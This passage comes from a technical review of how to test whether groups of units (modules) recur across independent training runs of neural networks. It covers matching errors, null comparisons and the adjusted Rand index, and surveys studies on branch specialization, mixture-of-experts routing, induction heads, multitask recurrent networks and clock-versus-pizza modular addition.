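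The choice of index may matter less than the other choices in the procedure. Lange and colleagues reported element-centric similarity, but they tried several indices on their partitions of single layers and got qualitatively similar results with all of them. For a test of recurrence, the adjusted Rand index is a sensible default, and reporting the full table of shared memberships lets readers compute any of the others.

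### Errors in the matching

Suppose two runs have identical modules, but a random fraction e of the units have the wrong partner. Both units of a pair have the right partners with probability (1 − e)². These pairs have the same status in both runs. In every other pair, at least one unit has in effect a random label, so the pair is together in run B only as often as chance predicts. Since a and b are equal here, the number of pairs together in both runs is about

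t = (1 − e)²a + [1 − (1 − e)²]a²/N

Putting this into the formula for the index gives

ARI ≈ (1 − e)²

If 10% of units are matched to the wrong partner, identical partitions score 0.81 on the index. The score falls to 0.49 with 30% errors and 0.25 with 50%. If both runs are matched to a shared order and each has its own 30% of errors, the score is about 0.7⁴, or 0.24. A low score can therefore come from matching errors even if the modules are the same.

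The same factor applies when the modules differ. If the index would be T with a perfect matching, it is about (1 − e)²T with a matching error rate of e. The factor also multiplies the within-run ceiling, so with a ceiling of 0.80, two runs with the same organisation and 30% matching errors would score about 0.39.

The correlations that Li and colleagues measured suggest how serious this could be. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, and in the fourth layer 92% had none. If all these units had random partners, identical modules would score 0.69 in the first layer and less than 0.01 in the fourth. That assumption is pessimistic, since a weakly correlated partner can still be the right one or belong to the right module. Even so, a score near zero in the fourth layer would be almost uninformative.

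Errors within a module, such as swaps between near-duplicates, don't change any labels, so the index falls by less than the formula predicts. Errors that mix up whole groups of units can lower the index more.

For independent runs, e is unknown, but a noisy copy or a sibling network probably gives a lower limit on it. An exact shuffled copy is less informative. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) reports that weight matching recovered every unit in such copies of VGG11 and ResNet18, so e was 0.

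Another check is to recompute the index using only pairs whose correlation on fresh inputs exceeds 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.7. If the index rises steadily, matching errors are a likely reason for its low value over all pairs, though the units that match best may also have the clearest modules. At each threshold, the baseline has to use the same units as the index.

### Why whole-network scores are too high

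Matching never pairs units from different layers. If each module also lies within one layer, two units in different layers are in different modules in both runs. The adjusted Rand index counts this as agreement beyond chance, because the random partitions it uses as a baseline mix units from different layers.

For example, suppose a network has two layers of six units. In each run, each layer splits into two modules of three, and the modules from the two runs overlap by 2, 1, 1 and 2 units. Within either layer, six of the 15 pairs of units share a module in each run, and two pairs do so in both. The number expected by chance is 2.4, so the index is (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4), or −0.11. Nine out of ten random matchings of the layer produce these overlaps.

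The whole network has 66 pairs of units. Each run puts 12 pairs together, and four pairs are together in both runs. The number expected by chance is now only 2.2, so the index is (4 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.2), or 0.19. The index has gone from slightly negative to clearly positive, although the modules have not changed. With ten such layers it would be 0.31.

The simplest solution is to compute the index for each layer separately. This doesn't work well for modules that span several layers, like those of Filan and colleagues, because it ignores whether units in different layers belong together. In that case, the researcher can keep the whole-network score but find the baseline by shuffling the partners many times within each layer. In the example, these shuffles average 0.27. The observed 0.19 is below that, and rescaling gives

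(0.19 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = −0.11

which is the same as the index within a layer. If the partition includes the network's inputs and outputs, they should stay in place during the shuffles, since their identity is never in doubt.

### When the matching forces the agreement

The circularity can be strong when the same activations are used to match the units and to define the modules. Suppose units a₁ and a₂ of run A have a correlation of 0.9 and are therefore in the same module. Activation matching pairs them with b₁ and b₂ in the other run, and each pair also has a correlation of 0.9. If the rest of each partner's activity is unrelated to the other units, b₁ and b₂ have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, so they are likely to be in the same module too. If the matched pairs had a correlation of only 0.4, the figure would be 0.14, so the problem is worse when the units match more closely.

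Circularity can also produce agreement when most of the pairs are wrong. Suppose half of the units in each run become more active as images get brighter, and the other half become less active. Activation matching will pair units in each half with units in the corresponding half of the other run. Clustering by correlation will then divide both runs into these two halves. The index could be close to 1 even if no unit were paired with its true partner, and brightness might have nothing to do with the task.

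There are two main remedies, neither of them perfect.

The first, already recommended, is to match units by weights and cluster them by activations, or the reverse. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a simple matching method for networks with one hidden layer of 256 or 1,024 units. It describes each unit by a list of its incoming and outgoing weights, then repeatedly matches every run to the average of all runs. A researcher could then find modules from the activations. But a first-layer unit's activations follow directly from its incoming weights and the inputs, so the incoming weights aren't really separate evidence. With one hidden layer, matching on the outgoing weights alone would keep the evidence more separate, and it is possible because the output classes are in the same order in every run.

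The second is to match the units on one set of inputs and cluster them on another. This prevents chance correlations in one sample from affecting both steps. It doesn't help with the brightness example, because brightness would affect both sets of images in the same way.

### Null comparisons

A null comparison repeats the measurement where no real correspondence exists. No single one covers every source of false agreement.

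| Null comparison | What the researcher does | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | Shuffles the partners within each layer | Module sizes and the layer artefact |
| Shuffled inputs | Reorders one run's inputs and matches by activations again | Pairs that correlate by chance |
| Shuffled weights | Shuffles one run's weights within each layer, then clusters and matches again | The mix of large and small weights |
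| Untrained pair | Applies the whole procedure to two networks with random starting weights | The architecture and the inputs |

Random matchings take the least computation because they need no new clustering. If the real score is higher than all 999 random scores, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. But passing this test shows only that the matching carries some information about the modules, and the brightness example would pass easily.

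Shuffling the inputs is stricter because it repeats the search for partners on the shuffled data. Dravid and colleagues did this for matched units, with three random reorderings at each model size. Each unit keeps the same distribution of activations, so the null accounts for units that fire rarely. Applying the same reordering to every unit in a run also preserves the correlations within that run. This suits a test of modules, because the run keeps exactly the same correlation-based modules and loses only its correspondence with other runs.

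A null model with shuffled weights is most useful when both the matching and the modules depend on weights, because it then includes the agreement that comes from lining up heavy connections.

A baseline of untrained pairs would account for the brightness example, since random weights can also make units' activity rise or fall with brightness. Untrained networks can score surprisingly high on similarity. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with recordings of human brain activity. In the first visual area, V1, an untrained network resembled the brain more closely than a trained one, although it scored lowest in two later areas. That study measured a different kind of similarity, but it shows why a similarity of zero can be the wrong baseline.

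The real score should be higher than every null that applies. It is then helpful to place it on a scale from the highest null to the within-run ceiling:

(score − null) / (ceiling − null)

With a score of 0.50, a null of 0.15 and a ceiling of 0.80, the result is (0.50 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.54, so the runs reach about half of the agreement above the null that the method could have detected. If the ceiling is close to the null, this ratio is unstable and the test provides little evidence either way.

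### Different numbers of modules

All four indices work even when the two partitions have different numbers of modules, so that the table of shared memberships isn't square. Chavez, Valencia and colleagues (2010), in *Complex networks*, recommend the adjusted Rand index for brain networks partly because it can compare such partitions.

However, the index can't reach 1 in that case. Suppose run A has two modules of six units, and run B has the same first module but splits the second into two modules of three. Run B is consistent with run A and only more detailed, but the index is 0.72. Variation of information shows this relationship more clearly because it adds two separate uncertainties. Here, the uncertainty about a unit's module in run A once its module in run B is known is 0, and the uncertainty in the other direction is 0.5 bits. When one of the two is zero, the modules of one run fit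 completely inside those of the other.

Choosing one number of modules in advance and using it for every run avoids the problem. It is also reasonable to repeat the comparison for several numbers and report all the results, but not to pick the number with the best agreement. Romano and colleagues showed how strong the resulting bias can be by comparing random partitions of 100 objects, with two to ten modules, to a fixed partition with four. Normalised mutual information was most often highest for a partition with ten modules, even though none of the random partitions was related to the fixed one. The adjusted indices had less of this bias.

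### Many pairs from few runs

Ten runs form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each run appears in nine of them. Suppose one run is unusual and scores 0.1 with each of the others, while all other pairs score 0.6. The mean is 0.50. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.03. A jackknife that leaves out one run at a time, along with all its pairs, gives 0.10.

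Leaving out whole runs therefore estimates the uncertainty better. A bootstrap, which draws runs at random with replacement, also works if the researcher excludes pairs of a run with itself, which would score 1. It is simpler to divide the runs into pairs, using each run once. Ten runs give five independent pairs, and if each had an even chance of exceeding the median of its null distribution, all five would do so only about 3% of the time.

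Nellen and colleagues averaged the adjusted Rand index over only three seeds. Each run appears in two of the three pairs, so the pairs are not independent. An average over so few runs can show a large difference between training methods, but not how much a fourth run might vary. Putting all runs into one shared order makes the pairs more dependent on each other, because a single odd run can affect every matching.

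The spread between runs also does not measure the uncertainty from the choice of inputs. In the study of untrained image networks, scores barely differed between five seeds, but the uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger and left the comparison in one brain area unresolved. Estimating the full uncertainty requires resampling both the inputs and the runs.

### Comparing modules without matching units

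A researcher can match whole modules instead of units. To match them by function, the researcher removes each module, as in the earlier test on single units, and records how much the loss rises for each class of input. They then correlate each module's profile of loss increases with those from the other run and use linear assignment to pair the modules. This tests whether both runs have a module with the same function, even if different numbers of units perform it or no single unit has a close partner.

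*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling* (Vafaii, 2023) used a related method to match groups of mouse brain regions found with different random seeds. It paired the groups by linear assignment, scoring them by how similar their members were. Membership can be compared this way because a brain region keeps its identity from one analysis to the next. Hidden units don't keep theirs across separate training runs, so the matching has to use damage profiles instead.

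These profiles need their own baseline because some classes are hard for a network and almost any damage worsens performance on them, so unrelated modules can have similar profiles. The researcher should also remove random groups of units, with as many from each layer as the module has, and subtract their average profile from the module's. The null comparison then matches these random groups in the same way as the modules. The method works poorly on tasks with few classes. With only two, any two profiles whose values differ between the classes have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

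Another approach is to cluster the units of both runs together. For each convolutional layer, Li and colleagues computed all the correlations between units within and across two runs, applied spectral clustering, and then split the largest clusters further. This produced 43 to 155 clusters per layer. One cluster had four units from the first run and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. Other clusters contained units from only one run.

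The clusters averaged about four to six units from the two runs together, so they look more like sets of near-duplicates than large functional parts. With clusters this small, finding units from both runs is also weak evidence that modules recur. Four units drawn at random from the two runs would include both runs seven times out of eight. Shuffling one run's inputs before clustering would give a proper baseline.

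Li and colleagues also grouped the units of the first layer by how well units in one run predicted those in the other. Most of the smallest groups contained one unit from each run. This was partly due to the method, because its similarity table had no entries for pairs of different units in the same run, so the first merge had to join units from different runs. Including similarities within runs avoids this problem, but if correlations within a run are generally higher than correlations between runs, the clusters will tend to separate the runs.

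Joint clustering works for activations but not for a graph of weights, since no connections run between two separate networks.

### What to report

- The number of runs, what differed between them, and any runs left out.
- How the matching worked, which data it used, and the correlation of each pair on fresh inputs.
- How many units were silent or had no acceptable partner, and whether the comparison included them.
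- The definition of a module, the number and sizes of modules in each run, and when the researcher fixed these choices.
- Whether the matching and the modules used the same activations or weights.
- The table of shared memberships for each layer, with the adjusted Rand index and its random model.
- The ceiling from repeated analyses of one run, and the score of a noisy copy or sibling network after the full procedure.
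- The score for every null comparison, including an untrained pair.
- The range of scores over different matchings with nearly equal totals.
- An uncertainty estimate that treats runs, not pairs, as the independent units, and that includes the choice of inputs.

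## Groups of units that recur across runs

No published study seems to have matched the units of independent runs, found modules in each run, and compared the two partitions. Two literature searches found none, but neither was exhaustive. Lange and colleagues compared partitions, but only within one network at a time. Li and colleagues grouped the units of two runs together instead of finding modules in each run separately. The evidence that groups of units recur is therefore indirect, and in several of the studies below the researchers compared runs only by eye.

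### Clusters that span two image networks

The joint clustering by Li and colleagues, described in the previous section, comes closest to a direct test. They built a graph of each layer's units, joining two units with an edge if their correlation was above a threshold (0.2 in the second layer). They started with 40 groups in the first layer and 100 in each of the others, then split the largest.

| Layer | Units in both runs | Final clusters | Clusters from one run only |
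|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 192 | 43 | not reported |
| conv2 | 512 | 113 | not reported |
| conv3 | 768 | 130 | at least 30 |
| conv4 | 768 | 155 | at least 55 |
| conv5 | 512 | 131 | at least 31 |

The last column is an inference. Li and colleagues ranked the clusters by the similarity between their units from the two runs, and for the last three layers they plotted only the first 100. They say the omitted clusters all scored zero, which happens when all of a cluster's units come from one run. If so, at least 35% of the clusters in conv4 contained units from only one run. Five units drawn at random from both runs would all come from the same run only about 6% of the time, so clustering in this layer may have tended to separate units by run. But many of these clusters may have had only one or two units, in which case a high share of single-run clusters would be unremarkable.

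The clusters that spanned both runs often had an obvious theme. Conv1 had groups for edges at 45° and at 135°, and for blobs of colour. In conv2, besides the cluster for green objects, a cluster with three units from each run responded to red and magenta objects. The green cluster had four units from one run and three from the other, which fits the idea that runs can use different numbers of units for the same feature.

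Li and colleagues made no null comparison, and the first-layer groups were almost certain to recur. Networks trained on photographs almost always learn edge and colour detectors in their first layer, and two units that detect the same edge are correlated for that reason alone. A cluster of such units shows that a feature recurs, but not that different features are grouped in the same way across runs.

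A stricter test found much weaker evidence that groups recur. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) looks for the largest sets of units, in the same layer of two runs, that can reproduce each other's activations as weighted sums within a chosen error. Two sets can pass even if none of their units has an individual counterpart. Averaged over all pairs of five runs, the share of units in such sets was still very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. The two results are compatible because the graph of Li and colleagues links units whose correlation is only just above 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of a unit's variance.

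Layers close to the output sometimes matched well, but the paper attributes this to the training objective. Two accurate networks must produce nearly the same outputs, so the layers just below the output also become similar. A trained and an untrained network had little similarity in these layers, which is consistent with this explanation. High agreement in the last layers of two classifiers is therefore weak evidence that they organise their units alike.

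### Branches that specialise in the same way

Some architectures divide their units into groups before training. A *branch* is a sequence of layers that exchanges nothing with parallel layers until they rejoin. The original AlexNet has two branches, which let its designers train it on two graphics cards. After training, the first layer of one branch detected black-and-white edges, and that of the other detected broad areas of colour.

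*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that this split returns consistently when AlexNet is retrained. The split also appeared in other architectures when their first few layers had two branches, and in models trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. Matching branches between networks is trivial because there are only two ways to pair them. But Voss and colleagues don't say how many networks they trained or how they judged that a split had returned, and they give no null comparison.

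AlexNet's architecture guarantees two groups, so the informative result is which filters end up together. The two branches have the same design, so nothing in the architecture reserves one for colour. Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop produces the split during training. If a branch's first layer happens to contain slightly more colour detectors, features built on colour become more useful in its second layer, which makes further colour detectors more useful in the first. The loop can amplify any accidental imbalance, but it would produce the same division every time only if colour filters are generally more useful to each other than to edge filters. That would be a property of photographs, which make up both datasets.

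The pattern is much less clear in AlexNet's later layers. Voss and colleagues describe dozens of small clusters, each assigned to one branch, and say it is hard to be confident that these aren't patterns in noise.

Their probabilities come from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose layers mostly have four branches. In one layer, all nine units that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 units. If the nine had fallen at random, the probability of this would be

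(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248)

or about 2.5 in a billion. (Voss and colleagues give it as less than 1 in 10⁸.) In the next layer, all 30 curve-related units are in a branch with 96 of 480 units, which has a probability below 1 in 10²⁰.

These numbers rule out random placement within one trained network. They can't show that a second run would place the same features in the same branch, and Voss and colleagues offer only anecdotal evidence that branches for curves are common. Random placement is also an easy null hypothesis to reject, because the branches differ. In each layer, the branch that specialised has filters of 5 × 5 pixels, while its neighbours have 3 × 3 or 1 × 1 filters, and larger filters may suit some features better. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers are adjacent and contain fairly similar features, yet the branch with large filters specialised in colour in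 one and in curves in the other. Filter size is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, though it could still determine which branch specialises.

Ordinary networks without branches matter more for a question about modules. Voss and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, where there are no branches. The strongest singular vector separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to order units by the fineness of the patterns they detect. Both results held for a version trained on ImageNet and another trained on Places. The second result suggested that a network with more branches would also divide its units by fineness, and a small model with four branches in its first layer did roughly that.

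This is the article's best evidence that a grouping exists without being imposed, but the test has a weakness. A table of absolute values has no negative entries, so its strongest singular vector can be taken to have none either, and it can separate two kinds of unit just because one kind has larger weights. In the example below, each row gives the connections from one first-layer unit to two second-layer units.

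| | Separate groups | No groups |
|---|---|---|
| Colour unit | 3 and 0.5 | 3 and 2 |
| Edge unit | 0.5 and 2 | 1.5 and 1 |
| Strongest vector (colour, edge) | 0.92, 0.38 | 0.89, 0.45 |

In the first network, each unit connects mainly to a different partner. In the second, both units divide their weight between the partners in the same proportions, and differ only in that the colour unit's weights are twice as large. The decomposition gives nearly the same vectors for both networks. Rescaling every row and column to a common total before the decomposition would remove most of this ambiguity, as would finding modules with a method that accounts for each unit's total weight, such as the n-cut.

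### Experts that serve the same teachers

In a mixture-of-experts model, too, the architecture defines the groups, and training determines what each one does. In *PRISM*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Vision Transformer to imitate three larger image models, CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM. Four of its layers contain 15 experts each, and a router sends every token to three of them. Each training step uses one of the three larger models, chosen at random, as the teacher.

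Tang and colleagues recorded how often each expert was active for each teacher. They repeated the training with other random seeds and used the Hungarian algorithm to put the experts of every run into the order of the first. The tables then looked alike, with separate groups of experts for different teachers in the early and middle layers and more sharing in the deepest one. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the earliest of these layers as diffuse and a late one as sharply divided, so the differences between layers are less certain than the general pattern.)

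This is one of the few studies that match anything across runs before comparing it, but it matches whole experts, not the units inside them. It also reports no agreement score and no null comparison, which is needed because matching can produce agreement even between random preferences. If every expert in two runs preferred one of the three teachers at random, each teacher would have about five experts per run, and matching on these preferences would give about 12 of the 15 experts a partner with the same favourite teacher. If Tang and colleagues matched the experts using the same tables they then compared, the matching itself guaranteed considerable resemblance.

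The training method could also force the pattern. The router receives the teacher's identity along with the image, and learning from the three teachers often requires conflicting changes to the same weights. Tang and colleagues designed the model so that it could reduce these conflicts by using different experts for different teachers, so it isn't surprising that this happened in every run. Comparing experts within one teacher would be more informative. If the experts used for CLIP divided up animals, vehicles and buildings in the same way in every run, neither the teacher's identity nor the conflict between teachers would explain it.

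### Similar roles, different attention heads

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four training runs of a small language model, each with different starting weights and a different order of training data. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with no MLPs. They examined how each head affects the prediction of particular tokens, rather than matching heads between runs.

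Their measure is the *susceptibility* of a head for a token in its context. In simplified form, it is

χ = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

where L is the model's average loss, ℓ is its loss on that token, and the covariance runs over small random changes to the head's weights. If changes that make the model worse overall make this token's prediction worse still, χ is negative, and the head probably helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

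Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Wang and colleagues mapped 260,000 tokens using UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. Reordering the heads reorders each token's 16 numbers but leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, so maps from different runs can be compared without matching heads.

The four maps looked very similar. All were long and thin, with the ends of words along one side and repeated phrases along the other, and all had a protruding "fin" of spaces that follow other spaces. The fin developed less consistently, with a cluster of these tokens breaking away from the main body during training in the first two runs but not in the other two.

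Much of this similarity is little evidence of groups of heads. In the first run, 95% of the variance in susceptibility lies along a single direction in which all the heads rise and fall together, which makes the map long and thin. The groups show up mainly in the second direction, which accounts for only 2.6% of the variance. In all four runs, that direction separates the heads of the *induction circuit* from the others. This circuit continues repeated phrases, so after "the cat … the", it predicts "cat". One kind of head passes on information about the previous token, and an induction head uses that information to find what followed the current token when it last appeared. Wang and colleagues also include heads that attend to the current token. Earlier work on the same models had identified which heads fill these roles. These heads are written here as layer and head number.

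| Run | Previous token | Current token | Induction | Heads in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 | 5 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 | 5 |

This is fairly good evidence that a group with a known function recurs while its members' positions change. It also shows how comparing partitions could understate the recurrence. Suppose the circuit is one module and the remaining heads are another. Even if a matching pairs all three circuit heads of run 2 with circuit heads of run 1, the other two circuit heads of run 1 must be matched with heads outside the circuit. The adjusted Rand index is then only 0.52, although both runs have a complete induction circuit.

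Wang and colleagues made no null comparison for the maps. All four models learned from the same text with the same tokenizer, and predicting that text well requires treating word endings, repetitions and spaces differently. The researchers acknowledge that the tokenizer probably makes the fin more prominent. Maps of models trained on different text, or with a different tokenizer, would help show how much of the shared shape comes from the data.

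### Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

A recurrent network feeds its units' activity back into the network at every time step, which lets it remember earlier inputs. Neuroscientists train such networks on many simple laboratory tasks at once, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, or reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They compute each unit's *task variance*, how much its activity varies across the conditions of each task, and cluster units whose variances follow a similar pattern across tasks. Because the tasks are the same in every run, researchers can compare the clusters by function without matching individual units between runs.

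A network of 256 units trained on 20 tasks typically forms about 15 clusters this way, and switching off a cluster mainly harms the tasks it specialises in. Other runs with the same settings give similar results. For two unrelated tasks, A and B, the preference of a unit is

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

which is 1 for a unit that varies only in A and −1 for a unit that varies only in B. The spread of preferences in one run closely matches the average over 20 runs, with most units near one end or the other. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two runs. However, like the n-cut, it is a statistic of the whole network, and two runs could have the same spread of preferences for every pair of tasks while grouping the tasks differently within larger clusters.

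The number of clusters depends heavily on the choice of nonlinear function. Across 256 networks, it ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest numbers the method allowed. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smoothed ReLU, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or a version of tanh without negative values, had two. Each network had a different combination of settings, so these figures can't separate the effect of the settings from ordinary variation between runs, but the difference is too large to be mainly chance.

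Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show that a network without clusters of units can still use separate parts of its activity for different tasks. They trained networks on 11 of these tasks and focused on two that share no computation: responding in the opposite direction and choosing the stronger stimulus. With softplus, 74% of the units specialised in one of the two tasks, but with tanh only 30% did. They then looked for two parts of each network's activity where removing one harms only the first task and removing the other harms only the second. The table gives their score for this double dissociation. The score is lower if removing either part also harms the other task.

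| How the activity is divided | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By individual units, using their preferences | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By directions, after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By directions, after a more general linear change | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Learning the assignment of units, instead of basing it on preferences, raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Rotations have more freedom to fit the data than assignments do, but Saha and colleagues measured the damage on held-out data, so this freedom is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

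The nonlinear function can therefore largely determine the result of a recurrence test in advance. Two tanh networks might separate the same tasks in the same way and still fail every comparison based on lists of units, because the relevant parts are directions that involve all the units. Comparing subspaces, as with a transformer's residual stream, would be a better test for such networks.

The training objective can also impose modules. *Growing Brains* (2023) trained recurrent networks on 20 cognitive tasks with brain-inspired modular training, which gives each unit a position in space and penalises long connections. Units with similar task profiles ended up close together. As a null comparison, the paper shuffled the units' positions, and the trained networks fell well outside the shuffled range. Networks trained with an ordinary L₁ penalty lacked this spatial structure. Recurrence of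 the spatial layout would therefore reflect the penalty more than the tasks, although the penalty doesn't specify which tasks should share a cluster.

Other studies of recurrent networks compare how the activity changes over time rather than the units themselves. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for *fixed points*, states in which the activity stops changing. A ring of fixed points can store a direction because the activity settles at the point on the ring that corresponds to the stimulus and stays there. They call a reusable pattern like this a motif.

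They found that networks often used the same motif for several tasks. In networks trained on two related memory tasks, one ring stored the direction for both. This also happened in networks that were almost ten times larger and had no noise, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. But the exact arrangement of the fixed points differed between networks. In networks trained on 15 tasks, clusters of units carried the motifs when the activation function allowed only positive activity, and switching off a cluster harmed the tasks that used its motif. There is therefore better evidence that the function of these clusters recurs than that their detailed dynamics do.

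*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from thousands of networks with several common architectures. The geometry of the activity varied greatly between architectures, but the pattern of fixed points and the transitions between them was often the same. With so many networks, a few chance resemblances can't explain the result, but the tasks may, because a network that has to remember a continuous quantity needs a continuous set of stable states, whatever its units are like.

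The same reservation applies to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, which analysed 20 networks trained on five tasks that involve choosing between options. The networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks and a nearly perpendicular one for the fifth, in which the options appear one after another. The fifth task also made distinct demands on working memory, so the task itself may have required a separate subspace.

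## Runs that organise the same task differently

Two networks can give the same output for every input even though no reordering of their units makes their weights alike. Ainsworth and colleagues built such a pair by hand. The task is to determine whether two numbers between −1 and 1, x₁ and x₂, are both positive. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units, and an output of at least zero means yes.

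| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, h₁ | ReLU(x₁ + 1) | ReLU(−x₁) |
| First layer, h₂ | ReLU(−x₂) | ReLU(x₂ + 1) |
| Second layer, g₁ | ReLU(1 − h₁) | ReLU(h₁) |
| Second layer, g₂ | ReLU(h₂) | ReLU(1 − h₂) |
| Output | −g₁ − g₂ | −g₁ − g₂ |

In network A, x₁ + 1 is never negative, so h₁ only passes x₁ on, while h₂ tests the sign of x₂ by switching on when x₂ is negative. The second layer then tests the sign of x₁ and passes on the result for x₂. Network B tests x₁ in the first layer and x₂ in the second. For the input (0.5, −0.3), the first-layer activations are (1.5, 0.3) in A and (0, 0.7) in B. The second-layer activations are (0, 0.3) in both networks, and both output −0.3.

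There are only four ways to reorder B's units, and none removes the barrier. If B's first layer keeps its order, the network halfway between A and B always outputs −1, which means no. If that layer's units are swapped, the halfway network outputs yes whenever x₁ + x₂ is at least zero. Either way, it classifies 75% of inputs correctly, no better than always outputting no.

Both networks contain the two tests, but in different layers. A's first-layer unit for x₂ has a correlation of 0 with one unit in B's first layer and −0.89 with the other. Its correlation with g₂ in B's second layer is exactly 1. A search restricted to corresponding layers can't find this match.

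The example also shows how this affects a comparison of modules. In both networks, x₁ passes through h₁ and g₁, and x₂ through h₂ and g₂, so each has the same two modules. Activation matching keeps the second layer in order but swaps the units in the first, because two correlations of 0 are higher than two of −0.89. The adjusted Rand index for the four hidden units is then −0.5, even though both modules recur. Weight matching swaps both layers and gives an index of 1, but it pairs A's module for x₁ with B's module for x₂, which has a different job.

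Ainsworth and colleagues chose these weights, and gradient training may rarely produce such a pair. They conclude that when matching removes a barrier, it does so because of the training method rather than the architecture.

### Small differences at the start of training

Brain-inspired modular training, the method from the previous section that penalises long connections, makes the organisation of a network visible. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced it with a penalty proportional to

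Σ d |w|

where w is the weight of a connection and d is its length. Every 200 steps, the method also swaps units within a layer if this shortens the heavy connections. Most weights shrink to almost nothing, and a drawing of the rest shows the modules.

Liu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The network formed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to majority voting, but if each module could find the answer alone, the remaining two should have done much better. It seems more likely that each module supplies partial evidence and that the network needs all three.

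Liu and colleagues then repeated the training after adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁶ to the starting weights. The modules mostly stayed in the same positions, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output differed considerably from those in the original run. They suggest that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead to another solution. The swaps may add to this, since a tiny difference can also determine whether two units change places.

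Networks trained from entirely different seeds differed in detail but shared some features. Most had an odd number of modules, and a motif in which three units of the first hidden layer feed one unit of the second appeared many times. Liu and colleagues judged this by eye from a handful of drawings, and didn't test whether the modules of different runs do the same job. The penalty itself also favours small, sparse motifs.

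### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers know more about how networks compute addition modulo p than about almost any other task, so they can check whether two runs use different procedures. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two such procedures. Both place the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle, with number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the *frequency*, is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle.

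The *clock* procedure adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The *pizza* procedure takes the midpoint between the two points instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30° again. The scores for a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

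pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

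Two measurements distinguish the procedures. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way, as they should in a pizza network. *Distance irrelevance* is low if the score of the correct answer depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues give the values for one typical network of each kind.

| | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
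|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm depends largely on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with constant attention, which treats both input numbers equally, in varying proportions. One-layer transformers with little ordinary attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with a lot mostly learned the clock. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock. These settings don't completely determine the outcome, though, because after several tries a very wide network with only ordinary attention also learned the pizza algorithm.

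Many runs used neither procedure. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues give these shares but not the total number of runs. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and how they add is mostly unexplained. The test for circles was strict, so some of these networks may have used circles along with something else. Even so, the figures fit poorly with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which calls the circle a robust regularity and cites seven studies in support, including the one by Zhong and colleagues.

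### Are they really different procedures?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are the same. They collected all the first-layer units that shared one frequency in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in these units before the ReLU, and the inputs formed a filled disc, just as in a pizza network. The units were also most active when a was close to b, which was supposed to be a sign of a pizza network.

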